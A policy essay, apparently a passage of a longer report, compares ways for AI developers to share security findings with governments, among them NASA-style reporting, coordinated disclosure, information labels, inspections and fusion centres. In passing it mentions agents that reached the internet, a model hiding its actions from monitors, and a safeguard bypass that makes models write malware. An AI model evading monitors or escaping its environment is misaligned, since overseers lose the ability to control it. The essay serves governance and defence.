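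This is weak evidence that the rule worked. ASD also sent almost 80 percent more warnings that year, and its warnings helped victims identify more than 360 incidents. That is more than the increase of 271, although warnings presumably uncovered some incidents in the previous year too. Attackers may also have been more active. A better test would compare how soon and how fully companies reported similar attacks before and after November 2024, but ASD doesn't appear to have published those figures.

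Fear of regulators may also explain less of the under-reporting than the limited-use rule's design implies. In 2024–25, only 35 percent of federal bodies reported to ASD at least half of the incidents they saw, according to iTnews' *Government entities not reporting cyber incidents to ASD*. Government departments have less reason than companies to worry about fines or lawsuits. Many may have thought their incidents too minor to report, and a limited-use rule wouldn't change that.

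The rule also makes it harder for the public to check on companies and officials. ASD is exempt from Australia's freedom of information law, so a journalist can't request a developer's report or find out whether officials acted on it. The exceptions for royal commissions and coroners help, but mostly after something has gone badly wrong.

An Australian government paper proposed letting operators of critical infrastructure temporarily delay public disclosure of the most serious attacks, for about 30 days in its example (iTnews' *Gov proposes disclosure delay for most serious cyberattacks*). Such a delay can give engineers time to fix a vulnerability, but customers and investors have to make decisions without knowing about the attack.

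### Reporting to a body that can't punish

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake, but the warning hadn't reached TWA's pilots. *NASA ASRS Reports*, by the pilots' association AOPA, traces the US Aviation Safety Reporting System to a 1974 crash investigation, which revealed how little the various parties were telling one another.

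The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a voluntary reporting programme in April 1975, but pilots had reason not to confess mistakes to an agency that can suspend their licences. According to the FAA's *Advisory Circular 00-46D*, the agency decided that NASA should receive and analyse the reports instead, because this would keep people anonymous and bring in more information.

A pilot who nearly lands on the wrong runway can send NASA a report. NASA's analysts may call the pilot with questions. They then remove the names of people and companies and other identifying details, and return the part of the form with the pilot's name as a receipt. According to the FAA, NASA also publishes findings for the public, the aviation community and the FAA itself.

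The FAA can't use the report to punish the pilot, unless the report concerns a crime or an accident. If it learns of the mistake another way, such as from an air traffic controller, it can still rule that the pilot broke the rules but will often waive the penalty. The waiver covers only inadvertent mistakes, according to the law firm Shackelford. The pilot must also have filed the report within 10 days and have no violation on record from the previous five years, according to CFI Notebook's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program*. AOPA says pilots often file reports to get this waiver, so the programme doesn't depend entirely on public spirit.

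The protection used to be broader. The FAA came to believe that immunity was stopping it from enforcing its rules, and proposed a change in 1979. Pilots and others in aviation objected strongly, and the agency modified its plan. Designers of a similar system for AI would face the same conflict, since more generous immunity should bring in more reports but lets more carelessness go unpunished.

An AI version would need a recipient with technical skill and no power to punish. CAISI has the skill, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, which used export controls against Anthropic in June 2026. CAISI is less clearly separate from that department than NASA is from the FAA. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) suggests using federally funded research centres to assess frontier models, because limits on their outside work keep them from depending on developers for money. Such a centre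 might also be a suitable recipient for reports. Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, one of the centres FAS names, already coordinates the repair of software flaws.

### Can six companies be anonymous?

Removing names from a report can hide which pilot filed it, because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots. With only six developers, rivals could probably still recognise the company. The details that identify it may also be the ones other developers need to find the same fault.

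The recipient could wait until several companies had reported similar failures and then publish one combined account. This would better hide each company's identity but delay the warning. The recipient could also warn the other developers privately at once and publish the combined account later. Rivals might still guess who had made the mistake, so the system would offer confidentiality from the public and the regulator rather than full anonymity.

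Individual engineers would be harder to identify than companies. Pilots report for themselves, without needing their airline's permission. With a similar option, an OpenAI engineer could have told a neutral body about the agents that reached the internet in May 2026 without waiting for the leaders of the company's incident response to recognise the problem's importance. But this would probably have broken a confidentiality agreement with OpenAI, so the law would have to protect such reports explicitly.

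Aviation hazards are also often easier than AI hazards to fix without knowing who reported them. If several pilots misread the same chart, the FAA can correct it, but if one developer's model has learned to hide its actions from its monitors, officials can't do much until they know which model it is. A NASA-style system would therefore work better for near-misses with general lessons than for a dangerous fault in one model. The public would learn about common failures, but a hospital choosing between AI agents wouldn't know which company had the most failures.

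### Could coordinated disclosure cover dangerous capabilities?

In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, whoever finds a flaw first tells the company that makes the software, and often sets a deadline for a fix. If the flaw affects many products, or the company doesn't reply, a coordinator can contact everyone who needs to act. The details become public once a fix is available or the deadline passes.

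*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposed a similar process for AI abilities that could threaten public safety. A finder, such as a developer or an independent researcher, would report the ability to a coordinator inside the US government. The coordinator would pass important reports to "defenders", mainly agencies in working groups for different dangers. Defenders would get as much time as possible to respond before the information became public.

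If a developer used this process for the industrial controller, it would tell the coordinator that its model could break into a whole product line. The coordinator would alert the working group for cyber attacks, which would presumably include CISA. The group might ask the developer to run the model on other controllers and report any flaws it found to the manufacturers. Meanwhile, CISA could help waterworks disconnect vulnerable equipment from the internet.

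A single coordinator would save time for developers, who wouldn't have to explain the same finding to several agencies. It should also reduce the risk that a finding goes to an agency that can't act on it. O’Brien and colleagues want Congress to choose the coordinator and clarify the legal position of people who report. They also want a common scale for ranking reports, modelled on one that security staff use to decide which software flaws to fix first.

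Deciding what to report would be difficult. In interviews with O'Brien and colleagues, experts repeatedly complained that definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. A company that feared a penalty for staying silent might report every mildly worrying test, and the coordinator might overlook the serious ones. If a company wasn't sure a finding qualified for legal protection, it might report nothing.

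There is also no obvious time to publish a finding that models have a dangerous capability. When a manufacturer has fixed a software flaw, publishing the details tells customers why they should install the fix. But nobody can reverse models' general progress in designing viruses, and other developers' models may soon have the same ability. Defenders could ask for secrecy indefinitely, which would leave outside scientists unable to check the finding or help prepare. Officials could reduce this problem by setting a review date, after which they must give reasons for keeping the finding secret.

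The proposal partly relied on the reporting duties in Executive Order 14110, which President Trump later revoked. No government appears to have adopted the whole process. Gold Eagle, the Treasury's clearinghouse, coordinates the handling of software flaws but has no clear role in reporting a model's general abilities. OpenAI and Anthropic came closest to following the process with the cryptographic findings they disclosed in December 2026. They told the government early, withheld the methods and later told the public that weaknesses existed.

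### Controlling who sees the information

The simplest way to limit a report's spread is to label it. Banks label their FS-ISAC reports with colours from the Traffic Light Protocol, which security teams in many countries use.

| Label | Who may see the information | Possible AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Only the people in the exchange | How an unreleased model broke a widely used cipher |
| Amber, strict | The recipient's organisation | A bypass that developers haven't fixed |
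| Amber | The organisation and its customers, where they need to know | A flaw in an agent that hospitals use |
| Green | The wider security community | Payment patterns in a distillation campaign |
| Clear | Anyone | Advice after a fix is available |

Labels take almost no effort to apply and let a developer send a warning before lawyers have negotiated a contract. But they are a convention and don't by themselves override a court order or a FOIA request. They also work well only if the sender chooses the right one. If a developer marks an attacker's address red, the CISA analyst who receives it can't share it with the waterworks the attacker will try next. Developers could add a date on which a red label turns green, so that restrictions don't outlast the danger.

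A developer may prefer to let officials inspect documents about its internal security at its own offices. Federal examiners already work inside the largest American banks. A federal law also lets banks show their supervisors privileged documents without losing the privilege against anyone else. AI developers generally lack this protection when they deal with CISA.

An inspector could read the rules for accessing model weights, question the staff and watch them respond to a simulated theft. If she then left with only a short list of weaknesses, her agency would have little for a hacker to steal, and FOIA generally wouldn't cover the documents she had read but not taken. Anthropic already gives METR similar access.

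If an inspector can read documents only on company premises, a second expert can't check her judgement later without access to the same documents. If she says the model weights are safe and someone steals them a month later, Congress may struggle to find out what she saw. The agency could require her to keep a signed summary, and the company could preserve the documents in case an inspector general needs them. On-site inspection also doesn't work for urgent warnings, because other defenders can't block an attacker's network address if the inspector isn't allowed to take it off the premises.

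### Cleared staff and borrowed experts

Security clearances let agencies tell a few company employees about threats they can't discuss openly. Hersman proposes clearing a small core of experts and giving other people one-time briefings when they need to know about a particular threat. A developer's security chief could then learn which foreign service was targeting the company, but might not be allowed to tell her engineers why they had to rebuild part of the network.

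ASD has shown that an intelligence agency can regularly share intelligence with the secrets removed. According to Martin, more than 1,100 of the warnings ASD sent in the year to June 2026 used previously secret material that it had cleared for release. That figure doesn't show how many recipients acted on the warnings. Britain's experience was less encouraging. Its National Cyber Security Centre said in 2023 that only about 2 percent of the organisations it detected being attacked received a warning, and some of those thought it was a scam.

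Secondments, in which an organisation lends staff to another, can help build trust. Since 2017, Britain's Industry 100 scheme has brought company staff into the National Cyber Security Centre part-time while their employers keep paying them. An AI engineer on such a scheme could tell officials which questions to ask about a safeguard, and would return to her company knowing which officials to call.

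Borrowing staff from AI developers is harder in the United States. The main federal programme for exchanging staff excludes for-profit companies, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025). An agency can hire a developer's engineer as an expert or consultant, but she can't do the work of regular employees. It can also use a more flexible hiring power, but then it can't split her salary with the company, and government pay is much lower.

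The government has begun looking for other ways to borrow experts. The national security memo of June 2026 ordered a vetted reserve of outside AI experts whom agencies could call on, according to Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*. Rosen and Covino had proposed a similar arrangement, in which a council could summon experts once an AI incident became serious enough.

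Secondments can make worries about trade secrets worse, because a borrowed engineer is expected to return to her company. CAISI could keep her off work involving her employer's rivals, but there are so few developers that this would exclude her from much of the most useful work. The public may also wonder whether she is serving the government or her employer, so agencies should at least publish where their borrowed staff come from.

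### Would a fusion centre help?

A fusion centre combines information from several organisations so that analysts can see connections that no single organisation would see. For instance, a developer might notice someone asking about a rare toxin, while an intelligence agency knows that the same person recently tried to buy laboratory equipment. Either fact alone might not seem urgent.

Rosen and Covino want the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to do this work with CAISI. The intelligence office would gather classified threat information, and CAISI would contribute companies' reports and outside test results. The intelligence office would then send warnings to CISA and other defenders and, at suitable levels of classification, to companies.

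Hersman proposes a new AI Threat Fusion Center that would start with biological dangers, because more channels already exist for sharing information about cyber threats. The center would not spy or enforce the law, and companies would help govern it. They would send it suspicious patterns of use, dangerous prompts and findings about model capabilities, but no proprietary information or records that identify users. These limits would answer much of the concern about trade secrets and customers' privacy.

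The centre could also reduce a legal risk that is particularly serious for biological and nuclear findings. Hersman points out that export control laws restrict the sharing of some information about weapons. Sending a finding to the wrong recipient could be a crime, so a developer may be safer saying nothing. A centre with a clear legal mandate could tell the developer who may receive the finding. It could also combine anonymous data from several developers, so that competitors wouldn't have to exchange data with each other.

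Distrust of the government would be harder to overcome. Hersman wants firewalls to stop officials from using shared information for "punitive regulatory or law enforcement action". But officials and companies may disagree about what is punitive. If Amazon had reported the Fable 5 bypass to such a centre, Commerce could still have argued that withdrawing the model protected the public. A firewall should leave the government some way to restrict a dangerous model, but it wouldn't reassure developers much if it allowed any action officials called protective.

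A more workable rule might bar officials from using shared information to fine the company or cancel its contracts. They could still use it to restrict a model as an emergency measure, but only if they put their reasons in writing, let a technical body check them and set a date to reconsider the restriction.

The choice of host also matters. If the Director of National Intelligence ran the centre, companies would worry about the Federal Trade Commission's investigators, just as they do with the Super Intelligence Force.

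A centre that holds secrets from every developer would also be an obvious target for hackers. Most of its work would be classified, so waterworks and hospitals would depend on it for unclassified warnings. Journalists and outside researchers would be unlikely to find out if it ignored a threat. Congress could require an inspector general to publish how many reports the centre received and how long it took to act on them.

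### How much compulsion does each design need?

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study by the research organisation RAND, describes four governance models for making developers protect their AI systems. It draws on expert interviews and on seven American security programmes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. The ratings in the table are the researchers' judgements, since nobody has tried the governance models on frontier developers and measured the results.

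| Model | Who takes part | How others check security | Expected security | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | All high-risk developers, by law | Government inspections, attempted break-ins by government testers, incident and quarterly risk reports | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Developers that want to sell to the government | Outside audits, vulnerability scans, incident reports | Medium | Medium |
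| Industry certification | Developers that choose to join | Outside audits, vulnerability scans, incident reports | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Developers that choose to cooperate | No common checks | Low | Low |

Labels, clearances and secondments can work under the voluntary model in the last row, because both sides expect to gain from them. A limited-use rule needs a law, but the law restricts officials and doesn't force companies to share. Coordinated disclosure of capabilities could begin voluntarily, though O'Brien and colleagues also want stronger reporting requirements so that a developer can't keep a dangerous finding to itself.

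Inspections need more compulsion, because the companies with the weakest security have the most reason to refuse them. The government could make inspection a condition of selling to federal agencies, but this works only on companies that want the business. The Pentagon already keeps Claude out of its systems, for example, so threatening to withhold Pentagon contracts would add little pressure on Anthropic. Only the first model in the table would reach every high-risk developer. It would also give the government the most power over companies that already distrust it, so the model may also need a limited-use rule.

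Reporting in the aviation system is voluntary, but the system depends partly on compulsion, because pilots value the waiver only insofar as the FAA can punish them. US law imposes few penalties on developers for a near-miss with an AI agent, so a waiver would offer them little. It would become more attractive if Congress first required developers to report serious incidents, then reduced the fines for those that promptly reported their own mistakes.

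Industry certification resembles the Standards Authority for Frontier AI that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning in late 2026. Mitch and colleagues think companies might take rules more seriously if they helped write them, but expect the standards to be weaker because strict ones would discourage companies from joining. The public would depend on the certifying body to reveal failures, but its member companies would share an interest in keeping some failures quiet.

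### Three pieces of information

Suppose a developer could share three pieces of information. One is the address of a server that a hacker used to attack its network. Another is a safeguard bypass that gets several companies' models to write malware. The last is a test result showing that its unreleased model can break into industrial controllers 40 percent of the time. The table shows how each design would handle them.

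| Design | Attacker's server address | Safeguard bypass | Test result from an unreleased model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited-use rule | Good fit, because the developer is the victim | Doubtful, because the bypass may not count as a cyber incident | Doubtful, because the developer may not count as affected |
| NASA-style reporting | Too slow, because attackers change addresses | Useful for general lessons after a fix | Poor fit, because officials need to know which model it is |
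| Coordinated disclosure | Usually unnecessary | Good fit; affected developers fix it before publication | Good fit under the 2024 proposal; agencies prepare first |
| Distribution labels | Green, so many defenders can block it | Strict amber until developers fix it | Red for the method, green for advice to waterworks |
| Inspection on company premises | Useless to other defenders | Useful for checking the fix | Useful for studying the full records without copying them |
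| Cleared staff or a fusion centre | Can reveal who is behind the attack | Can reveal whether a foreign state is using it | Can reveal who wants to attack waterworks |

Speed and reach matter more than secrecy when sharing the address of the attacker's server. The attacker may notice that defenders have blocked the server and switch to another, but switching takes time. Elaborate protections would probably do more harm than good, because every legal check gives the attacker more time to use the server.

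The bypass is more dangerous to publish, but fewer people need it. Perhaps a dozen developers could fix their models, so sharing it only with them would leave few defenders uninformed. But it would leave out people who run freely downloadable models on their own computers, who can't rely on a developer to update those models. Customers also need to know eventually that the weakness existed. A publication deadline would stop developers from keeping an embarrassing bypass secret, whether they had fixed it or decided not to.

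The test result is the hardest to share safely as a single document, so the developer should divide it. It could send waterworks only a warning and advice, send CISA the success rate as well, and let CAISI test the model. Officials could tell the public that AI models can now attack this type of equipment, but leave out the developer's name and the method. People living near a vulnerable waterworks could then ask whether it had acted on the warning.
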